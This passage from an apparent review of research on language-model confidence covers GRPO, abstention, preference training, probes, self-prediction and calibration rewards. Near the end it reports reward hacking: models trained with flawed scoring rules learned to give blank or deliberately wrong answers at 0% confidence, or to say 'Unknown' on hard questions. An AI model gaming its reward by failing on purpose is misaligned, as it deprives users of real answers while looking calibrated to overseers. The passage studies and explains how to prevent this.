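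Other measures moved in different directions. These are the averages over five mathematics tests:

| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE, answer probability | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| AUROC, answer probability | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| Accuracy when also stating confidence | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.609 | 0.532 |

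Expected calibration error (ECE) improved because accuracy rose towards the model's confidence, which was already very high. But on both readings, confidence became worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, and stated confidence ended up close to chance.

The size of the rise in confidence is less certain than its direction. ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. With an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 42.5% on the 2024 AIME, ECE must be at least 0.55, but Ma and colleagues report 0.37. They probably calculated confidence one way for the average and another way for ECE.

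### Why more GRPO does not restore doubt

GRPO's relative score for each response is called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. If six of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The formula has no term for confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same value as an answer based on sound reasoning. If all eight responses are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. A question that the model always gets wrong therefore contributes nothing to the update and doesn't reduce the model's confidence in its wrong answer. Such questions are likely to be most common in the subjects where the model is weak.

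Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, examined how this training affects discrimination. They proved that, for a simplified form of GRPO, the update is the same as one that increases the expected value of

(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) · (R₁ − R₂)

for two random responses to the same question, where ℓ is a response's average log-probability per token. If one response is right and the other wrong, the product is the right one's lead in log-probability. Training raises the average lead, whereas AUROC depends on how often the lead is positive. Suppose two such pairs start with leads of 0.1 and 1, and training changes these to −0.1 and 3. The average has risen from 0.55 to 1.45, but the share of pairs in the right order has fallen from 100% to 50%.

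The proof shows that GRPO doesn't guarantee better discrimination, but it doesn't show that GRPO must make discrimination worse. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with mathematics models, however, accuracy rose during training while AUROC steadily fell. They attribute the decline to overfitting on easy examples, which made both right and wrong responses more probable. Their AUROC compares different attempts at the same question, so the result doesn't directly show whether a model became worse at telling its strong subjects from its weak ones.

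Another obstacle is that reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour the model already shows at least occasionally, so it can teach doubt only if some responses express doubt to begin with. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, looked for such responses by sampling three Qwen3 models before any further training. They took 64 responses per question on common-sense reasoning and content moderation, and recorded the probability the model assigned to its final answer after the chain of thought. Depending on the model and task, 94.6 to 99.9% of responses had an answer probability above 0.99, so GRPO had hardly any doubtful responses to reinforce.

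A second experiment suggests why. The researchers replaced a model's chain of thought with one from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92 to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final token evidently copies the conclusion of the preceding text. If a model reasons to B on six attempts and to C on four, the final letter may have a probability near 1 every time, and only output consistency would reveal the uncertainty.

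Yaldiz and colleagues also compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the correct answer letters. On the common-sense questions, GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 80.5% to 83.8% but lowered its ECE only from 0.168 to 0.148. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy less, to 81.3%, but cut ECE to 0.060. It also gave a lower ECE than GRPO on two out-of-domain test sets. This comparison doesn't isolate the training algorithm, because the GRPO models reasoned before answering and the fine-tuned models answered directly. Part of the difference in ECE may come from measuring the answer probability without a preceding chain of thought.

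### Reasoning training and abstention

The effect on willingness to answer needs separate evidence, since a model could have sharp probabilities and still decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and some lacked necessary information. For example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers counted admissions of ignorance, caveats and requests for clarification as abstention. A language model scored the responses and matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

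Researchers studied reasoning training by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less on mathematics and science questions that the researchers had made unanswerable by deleting necessary information. The models often invented the missing information. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but it abstained just as often or less. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

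Both reasoning models were trained on worked solutions from other models, not directly with a correctness reward. Tülu 3, a family of open models, gives more direct evidence about reinforcement learning because a version was published for each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, but that the next stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness, reduced it.

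The models' chains of thought contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers. A chain of thought could mention missing information and still be followed by a definite answer. A prompt describing when a model should not answer increased abstentions in both ordinary and reasoning models, with few additional unnecessary ones. Both results suggest that part of the problem is a low threshold for answering rather than a poor internal signal of uncertainty.

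The models date from 2025 or earlier. An unanswerable question also differs from one that a model merely can't answer. A model can notice that a dog's weight is missing by reading carefully, but it needs some measure of its own knowledge to recognise that its grasp of tax law is weak. The benchmark shows that reasoning training can encourage definite answers, but it doesn't measure how much of this effect occurs in subjects the model knows poorly.

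### Preferences for assured answers

Many answers can't be checked automatically, so developers also train on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models learn this bias. A plausible but made-up answer can then receive a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. The review adds that using language models as judges makes the problem worse.

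Even a mild rater preference for assertive answers can make a model much more assertive. Reward models commonly assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function from the abstention model above. Suppose raters choose the more assertive of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to assign the assertive answer a reward that is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405 higher. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of an assertive answer by exp(0.405 / β), which is about 58 when β is 0.1. A model that was initially assertive half the time would become assertive 98% of the time.

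These figures are hypothetical, but the calculation shows how a modest preference could produce a nearly uniform tone. The pressure would be as strong in subjects the model knows poorly as in those it knows well, unless raters could tell which answers were wrong. A rater who can't check a legal claim has little to judge it by except tone and fluency, and a user who can't check it either may trust it for the same reason. Ma and colleagues name health care, finance and law as fields where overconfident answers could mislead people.

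The evidence for this cause is weaker than for correctness-only reinforcement learning. The review only reports a general observation about raters, and the Tülu results partly contradict it, since preference training increased abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question. Kalai and colleagues also cite work in which preference training reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers. The effect of preference training therefore depends on what the raters reward. Raters who mark down unsupported claims would push a model in the opposite direction from raters who favor an assured tone.

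### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Supervised fine-tuning can encourage guessing when its example answers contain facts the model hasn't learned. For each example, training minimises −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the desired answer. If the model gives someone's correct birthday a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1. If it hasn't learned the birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, the loss is 5.9, so the unfamiliar example pushes the weights to change much more.

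The model can reduce this loss by memorising the date, and also by becoming more willing to give a specific date when it has little evidence for one. The memorised date helps with only one question, but the willingness to answer could affect many others. The examples would teach the model to override the default "can't answer" response described in the previous section, even for names it doesn't recognise.

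Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) that fits this account. Fine-tuning on new information at first reduced the rate of invented answers and later increased it. The model probably starts with examples that match what it learned before, and learns the unfamiliar ones only with longer training. If so, stopping early would prevent some of the later increase.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always produce overconfidence. It improved calibration in experiments by Yaldiz and colleagues, and it made Tülu more willing to abstain on most kinds of unanswerable question. The main exception was questions with missing information, where abstention dropped sharply. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such questions. The outcome seems to depend on whether the example answers suit the model being trained. People or stronger models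 usually write those answers, and their knowledge can differ greatly from the model's. A correct answer to a hard legal question may then teach a model to answer such questions confidently without giving it the knowledge to answer the next one correctly.

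## Training on a model's own graded answers, and how far the lesson carries

A direct way to teach a model how reliable it is would be to train it on its own record of right and wrong answers. The model answers many questions, a program or another model grades the answers against known solutions, and the model learns to predict the grades. The previous section ended with example answers that contain facts the model hasn't learned. Graded answers avoid that mismatch because they record what this particular model gets right and wrong. The method makes the model's confidence much more accurate on questions like those in the training data, but much less of the improvement carries over to new subjects.

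### The recipe

The predictor can be the model itself, fine-tuned to write a number next to its answer, or a probe, a small added layer that converts the model's internal activations into a number between 0 and 1. Some versions predict before the model answers, as Kadavath and colleagues did with P(IK), and others give the predictor the proposed answer.

The labels can be as simple as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As with P(IK), the predictor still learns a probability, because its best prediction for questions it can't distinguish is the share the model got right.

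What a predictor learns from a model's graded answers depends on which questions it can tell apart. If it recognises only the topic, it will learn the model's average accuracy on each topic. A predictor that also detects the model's uncertainty about a particular question can separate right answers from wrong ones within a topic, and is more likely to work on topics it wasn't trained on.

### Stated confidence in arithmetic

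In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state calibrated confidence in its own answers, which to their knowledge no one had done with a language model before. They used the 175-billion-parameter version, which was erratic at arithmetic. They divided arithmetic problems into narrow types, such as adding numbers of a given length, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on 100 problems of each type. If it got 19% of one type right, they labeled every training example of that type 19%, including the ones it had answered correctly.

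The training set had about 10,000 problems, mostly addition and subtraction. The researchers then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on problems with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3's answers stayed fixed, so only its confidence could change.

| Source of confidence | Brier score, several right answers | Brier score, multiplication and division |
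|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Answer probability, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True" after fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| One constant value, chosen on the training set | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence did best on the problems with several right answers and worst on multiplication and division, where even a constant value scored slightly better. The first result is less impressive than it looks because the constant it was compared with was far too low. That constant was chosen on the training set, and GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the kinds of problem in that set but 65% on those with several right answers. Lin and colleagues' figures imply that a constant equal to the true accuracy would have scored about 0.244, not much worse than the trained model's 0.220. The trained model was also underconfident on these problems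 because it had learned from harder ones.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 had only learned to associate surface features, such as long numbers, with difficulty. They trained a simple statistical model on the same labels, giving it only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It scored 0.297 on the problems with several right answers, against 0.290 for GPT-3 in that comparison, and 0.177 against 0.127 on multiplication and division. Surface features could therefore account for nearly all of GPT-3's performance on the first test set but not the second. GPT-3 also did almost as well with 50 labelled examples in its prompt as with fine-tuning. Fifty examples cover very few kinds of problem, which suggests that the model already had some internal measure of difficulty and only had to learn to express it.

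### What a thousand graded examples achieve

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) moved from arithmetic to general knowledge, using three open models, LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, and their chat versions. The models answered about 20,000 questions from 16 existing datasets. The main test was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, given both as multiple choice and with the options removed. GPT-3.5 graded the free-text answers. In a check on five subjects, its estimates of a model's accuracy differed from human estimates by 8.7 percentage points on average, so some of the grades were wrong.

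The researchers compared a probe, which is a small layer added to the unchanged model, with two versions that also trained the model's internal features. Both versions used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights alone. The probe beat untrained methods on multiple-choice questions. On free-text answers, good results required training the features too, and the best version phrased the task as a yes-or-no question. An unchanged model's activations evidently contain information about correctness that a probe can't fully extract.

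Training on about a thousand graded examples was enough to beat the simpler methods, and worked nearly as well as training on 20,000. Because most of the gain came so early, the training probably did more to bring out information the model already had than to teach it new facts about its performance. Adding a penalty for changing the model's answer distribution lowered average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 but barely changed AUROC.

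The training carried over in several ways. Confidence estimates were about as good in the social sciences, which hardly appeared in the training data, as in other subjects. Predictors trained on free-text answers worked on multiple-choice questions, and those trained on multiple-choice questions worked on free-text answers, though less well. The trained models were also less confident on questions with no known answer.

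Programming was a harder test because the training data contained no programming problems. On 62 easy ones, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.85 for Mistral 7B, and ECE fell from 0.70 to 0.21. The smaller LLaMA-2 also improved in AUROC, from 0.57 to 0.80, but it solved only two of the 62 problems, so that figure means little. Its ECE rose from 0.41 to 0.46, and the calibration of the chat version of Mistral also worsened slightly.

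Kapoor and colleagues then tested how much of this result came from recognising the topic. They kept the questions and the grades but replaced the models' answers in the training data with other, incorrect ones. A predictor trained on this data could learn which questions the model tends to get wrong, but not how a right answer differs from a wrong one. It did about as well as the probe and clearly worse than the full method. A good part of the result therefore comes from recognising hard questions, and the rest from judging the answer itself.

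### A model that answers and states its confidence

Kapoor and colleagues used one set of weights to answer and another to estimate confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to do both in one response. For each question, they sampled several answers, counted how many matched the most common one, and looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right. If answers with 90% agreement were right 60% of the time, the training example paired the most common answer with a confidence of about 60%.

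The table gives results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on the first three sets together.

| Test questions | In the training mix | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level exams (MMLU-Pro) | yes | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | yes | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | yes | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
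| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | no | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | no | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law (LegalBench) | no | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The gains are large in the familiar subjects and modest in medicine and law. After training, the model's confidence still separated right legal answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance. On the misconceptions, discrimination improved but calibration got worse.

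In a variant of the experiment, the researchers trained the model to state the raw level of agreement between its answers, without converting it to accuracy. AUROC in the familiar subjects hardly changed, but ECE ended between 0.23 and 0.40 instead of between 0.04 and 0.08. Agreement was enough to rank answers by how likely they were to be correct, but the model needed the grades to learn what accuracy each level of agreement corresponded to. That correspondence may differ between subjects.

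Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to say which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Models trained to rate single answers didn't reliably get better at comparing questions, and models trained to compare questions didn't get better at rating answers, even though both tasks seem to need the same knowledge. Training on both tasks together gave somewhat better results in new subjects, with an AUROC of 0.66 and an ECE of 0.15 in law.

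### Two signals in one predictor

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what this kind of training teaches. They trained ten small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families to predict their own accuracy before answering. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, a medical exam set and generated arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had four-option and ten-option versions, making five dataset variants in total.

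The researchers split every dataset by topic. Training on MMLU-Pro left out computer science, history and philosophy, and training on medicine left out ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases. The arithmetic test set was multiplications by a one-digit number. They chose the splits so that the models were about as accurate on the test topics as on the training topics.

Because the models answered with a single letter and no chain of thought, the researchers could read their accuracy directly. Accuracy on a question here means the probability that the model gives to the right option. They measured output consistency from the same probabilities:

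Consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the distribution over the options and M is the number of options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 in one case and 0.01 in the other.

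The training added LoRA matrices and a probe at the end of the network, and minimised the squared difference between predicted and actual accuracy. Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the test topics. Afterwards, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73, and the improvement held for every model and dataset. This somewhat exaggerates the effect of training, because it compares numbers written by the untrained models with the output of a probe.

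An average of 0.73 hides a difference between subjects. These are the correlations for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, on the four-option test sets:

| Test questions | Predicted confidence and accuracy | Predicted confidence and output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The predictor learned its training target in arithmetic, but in medicine it learned something closer to output consistency, which it was never trained to predict. It gave high confidence to many questions on which the model's accuracy was near zero because the model kept choosing the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of blind guessing, although the model's accuracy on many questions was lower.

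The other models mostly showed the same pattern. Yax and colleagues found that, on average, a predictor's correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than its correlation with consistency for MMLU-Pro and medicine, but 0.27 higher for arithmetic.

To test whether arithmetic is simply a subject in which models can predict their accuracy, the researchers ran every trained predictor on all five test sets. Predictors trained on arithmetic followed accuracy in arithmetic and consistency everywhere else. Those trained on MMLU-Pro or medicine followed consistency on every test set, including arithmetic. So the difference came from how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test topic, one-digit multiplication, is new in name, but it lies between easy addition and harder multiplication, which were both in the training set. Ophthalmology had no training topics that close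 to it.

They then used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, to measure the average distance from each of 38,581 test questions to its 100 nearest training questions. Predicted confidence was closer to accuracy for questions near the training data and closer to consistency for questions further away. The correlation between distance and this shift was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Some of that may reflect the many other differences between arithmetic and the remaining subjects.

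The correlation with consistency peaked early in training and then stayed stable. Later, on MMLU-Pro and medicine, the predictors came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but never on the test topics. This later stage resembles memorising which questions the model gets wrong. A developer who watched only the training questions would see confidence keep improving long after it had stopped improving on new subjects.

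Consistency depends on the same probabilities that produce the answer, so a probe at the end of the network might just be copying them. Yax and colleagues repeated the experiments with the probe in the middle of the network, and the average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. The predictors still followed consistency in medicine and on MMLU-Pro. In arithmetic, they had followed accuracy much more closely than consistency, but with the probe in the middle that gap shrank. The network therefore contains information about how consistently the model will answer well before the output.

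These results come from models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, with weights compressed to four bits. The questions were all multiple choice, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. The training also left the models unable to answer questions, so the predictor has to run as a separate copy of the model. The experiment shows what a network can learn about its own accuracy, but not whether one model can learn this and still answer questions as before.

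### Confident errors in unfamiliar subjects

A model with strong and weak subjects would benefit most from learning to recognise errors in the weak ones without a large graded set for each. Output consistency makes this partly possible. When a model is guessing and spreads its probability over several options, a predictor trained on other subjects can assign lower confidence to the answer. Such guesses made up most errors in the experiments by Cheang and colleagues described earlier.

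A predictor that follows consistency misses errors that the model repeats with confidence. If a model trained on graded mathematics and medicine gives 97% probability to a wrong answer in tax law, the predictor will probably rate that answer as highly as a well-known fact. More graded mathematics wouldn't help, because the predictors learned to follow accuracy only when they were trained on questions close to the test question. Yax and colleagues suggest that errors of this kind may be undetectable from inside the model.

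The effect can also make confidence too high across a whole subject. Suppose answers with a consistency of 0.9 are right 90% of the time in the training subjects but only 60% in law. A predictor that relies on consistency would still assign about 90% confidence to such answers in law.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found a similar split between ranking and scale in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to predict whether other models' answers to MMLU questions were right, and tested it on trivia. Its AUROC of 0.896 matched that of a predictor trained on trivia itself, but its ECE was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Using 5% of the graded trivia answers to correct the scale lowered ECE to 0.031 and left AUROC at 0.896. A small graded sample from a weak subject can thus correct the overall level of confidence there, but in this test it did not help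 identify which high-confidence answers were wrong.

Earlier work on probes had suggested the same thing. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) compared probes trained to predict the spread of a model's answers with probes trained to predict correctness. The first kind was better at detecting wrong answers on unfamiliar tasks, even though it was trained without grades. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes work reasonably well on new datasets within a domain but not consistently across domains, for example from factual knowledge to mathematics.

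Some evidence points to a signal of correctness that transfers better to new questions. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), small non-linear probes trained only on trivia beat conventional probes in five of six tests on two other sets of questions. This suggests that simple linear probes miss some of the information about correctness in a model's internal state. However, the result doesn't establish that the new probes can catch errors a model confidently repeats, and all three datasets are question answering, so they may differ only modestly.

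### Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can

Much of this research assumes that a model has privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about its own reliability that an outside observer lacks. If so, training a model on its own record of right and wrong answers should work better than training another model on that record. Otherwise, the record matters more than which model is trained on it. Kadavath and colleagues found only slight differences between how two models rated questions that just one of them could answer, and most later tests have found little or no advantage for the model itself.

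Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, after training, predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 did. Mistral may simply have known more of the answers. Xiao and colleagues addressed this possibility with two larger models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and had each predict both its own correctness and the other's. Qwen was better at judging both models when the predictors could see the proposed answers, but the two did about equally well when they saw only the questions. In predicting whether Llama would answer correctly, Llama was right 77.6% of the time and Qwen 78.2%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Llama gets about 78% of these questions right, so always predicting success would have worked equally well.

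In more telling experiments, they trained Qwen3-8B as a shared predictor on the graded answers of eight models, including its own, and compared it with predictors trained on one model's answers. The shared predictor predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's own answers. It also predicted Phi-3-mini's correctness better than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's answers, although its own training data included none of them. The shared predictor was trained on more graded answers, which probably helped, but the extra answers came from other models, so much of what it learned must apply to language models in general.

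Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such tests can hide real self-knowledge. In their data, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so one model's estimate of its own chance of being right is also a good guide to another's. The researchers trained probes on one model's activations to predict whether that model or a different one would answer correctly, then looked only at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

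On the full test sets, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's activations. They did better on the factual questions where the models disagreed, by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC in most comparisons. This advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew towards the output, as expected if it came from recalling facts. There was no advantage in mathematics. Selecting disagreements puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, since any signal about the outside model's success then misleads it about the other model's. The results are still good evidence that activations contain some model-specific information about factual recall, but this information adds almost nothing on an ordinary mix of questions.

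*No Answer Needed* (2025) offers another hint that internal activations matter. It used trivia questions to train both probes on a model's activations and outside predictors that used only a numerical summary of the question's text. The outside predictors did slightly better than the probes on trivia but lost much more accuracy on other datasets. This fits the findings of Yax and colleagues, since a summary of the text can reveal the topic but not how settled the model's answer is.

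Without confidence training, a model's stated confidence contains even less information specific to that model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question in six test sets. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model was confident and another wasn't, the confident one was hardly more likely to answer correctly. Between models of similar accuracy, this small advantage disappeared except in one set of mathematics problems, where reasoning models were solving the problem before saying yes or no.

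Moran and Whiting also asked individual models the same yes-or-no question 20 times and compared each model's share of yes answers with the average verdict of all the models. In six of seven comparisons, the average verdict predicted a model's success better than the model's own answers did. In law, Gemini Flash's own answers had an AUROC of 0.47, no better than chance, compared with 0.53 for the average verdict. Yes-or-no answers are a crude measure, so the study may have missed finer differences. It also doesn't show what training could add.

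The dispute extends to predicting behaviour other than correctness. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained on records of their own behaviour predicted it better than other models did, although GPT-3.5 did not do so on the tasks used in training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that observers predicted a model's behaviour better when given its own explanations of its answers than when given explanations by other models that had given the same answers.

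By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on predicting their own behaviour, and found that a model trained on the other's record did as well as one trained on its own. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models given their own measured history predicted their behaviour less well (correlation 0.19) than an outside model given the same history (0.28).

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model could predict its behaviour by self-simulation, which means internally computing the response it would give and reading off the property in question. This would still be useful for confidence because it could show that the model has no settled answer, but it would not reveal that a settled answer is wrong. Information about a model's weak subjects therefore has to come largely from graded answers in those subjects, and another model can learn from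 those answers about equally well.

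## Training with rewards for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can use grades directly, whereas fine-tuning on graded answers requires someone to work out confidence targets before training starts. The model gives an answer and a confidence, a program checks the answer, and the reward depends on the stated confidence and whether the answer was correct. The model keeps producing new answers during training, so the grades reflect its current ability. The main risk is a badly chosen reward, which can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. With a sound reward, models in several experiments learned to state confidence that varies with their chance of being right, though less accurately on unfamiliar kinds of question.

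### Correctness minus the squared error

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, short for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". From the usual reward for a right answer, it subtracts the squared confidence error that the Brier score averages:

R = a − (q − a)²

As in the Brier score, *a* is the outcome and *q* is the stated confidence. The reward is therefore 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 20%, it is 0.36 or −0.04.

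If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

E[R] = p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misstating confidence, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The expected reward is then p², which rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If its best answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.40. Switching to an answer with a 20% chance and stating 20% earns 0.04. Giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% earns zero, less than any honest attempt with some chance of success.

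Once a model has learned to state low confidence in a subject such as law, RLCR's formula rewards it less for improving there. At confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, so the difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. Under a correctness-only reward, it is always 1. GRPO normally divides rewards by their standard deviation, which would offset part of this effect, but Damani and colleagues left that step out.

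### Rewards that pay for deliberate errors

The correctness term is essential. If the reward is the Brier penalty alone, an honest attempt with probability p of being correct receives −p(1 − p) on average, or −0.21 at a 70% chance. A deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence receives zero, the highest possible score, and a model can do this on any question by leaving the answer blank. Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained for correctness and continued training it with the Brier penalty alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but reduced its accuracy to zero.

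Log loss, another proper scoring rule, allows the same trick even with the correctness term. It adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one, so an honest attempt earns on average

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. A deliberate error stated with 0% confidence again earns zero, so the model would do better by answering wrongly. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this holds whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

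Damani and colleagues derive a general condition for avoiding the problem. When the stated confidence q is low, a scoring rule penalises a right answer more than a wrong one, and the reward for correctness must be at least as large as the difference. For the Brier penalty the difference is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just enough. For log loss it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed reward is enough. Doubling the Brier penalty also violates the condition, because an honest attempt with probability p of being right then earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%.

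Tan and colleagues tested whether a model learns to exploit these loopholes in real training. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on mathematics problems and on two versions of HotpotQA. In one version they removed two passages at random, which sometimes took away the evidence the model needed. The table shows the model's accuracy after training.

| Reward | Mathematics (DeepMath), easy | HotpotQA with passages removed, easy | HotpotQA with passages removed, hard | Ordinary HotpotQA |
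|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier penalty or log loss only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log loss | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty (RLCR) | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |

The flawed combinations hurt accuracy most on hard questions. On HotpotQA with passages removed, the doubled Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The same reward did almost no harm on ordinary HotpotQA. A developer who checked only average accuracy and calibration could therefore miss that the model had stopped attempting some questions in its weak subjects.

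A model trained on a reward with a loophole may not learn to exploit it. Damani and colleagues also combined correctness with log loss. Their 7-billion-parameter model gave up completely on a toy task of predicting random draws, but on HotpotQA it kept 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of deliberate errors. Tan and colleagues avoided the problem by scaling the log-loss term down to about a fifth, which leaves an incentive to fail only when the chance of being right is below about half a percent.

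RLCR penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but other sound rewards can penalise one more than the other. Tan and colleagues tested a range of these rewards, and the trained models mostly leaned towards the error that was penalised less. A developer could use this to make a model err on the side of doubt. However, the reward that most favoured underconfidence lowered accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%, even though a model can't increase its expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

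### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model. The model had to write out its reasoning, give an answer, analyse what might be wrong with it, and end with a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. A third of the HotpotQA questions came with both of the passages needed, a third with one and a third with neither, so that training included questions the model could not reliably answer.

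For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a second model of the same size to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. This is the method described in the previous section.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain AUROC | Out-of-domain ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
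| HotpotQA, correctness only, with second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, correctness only, with second model | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
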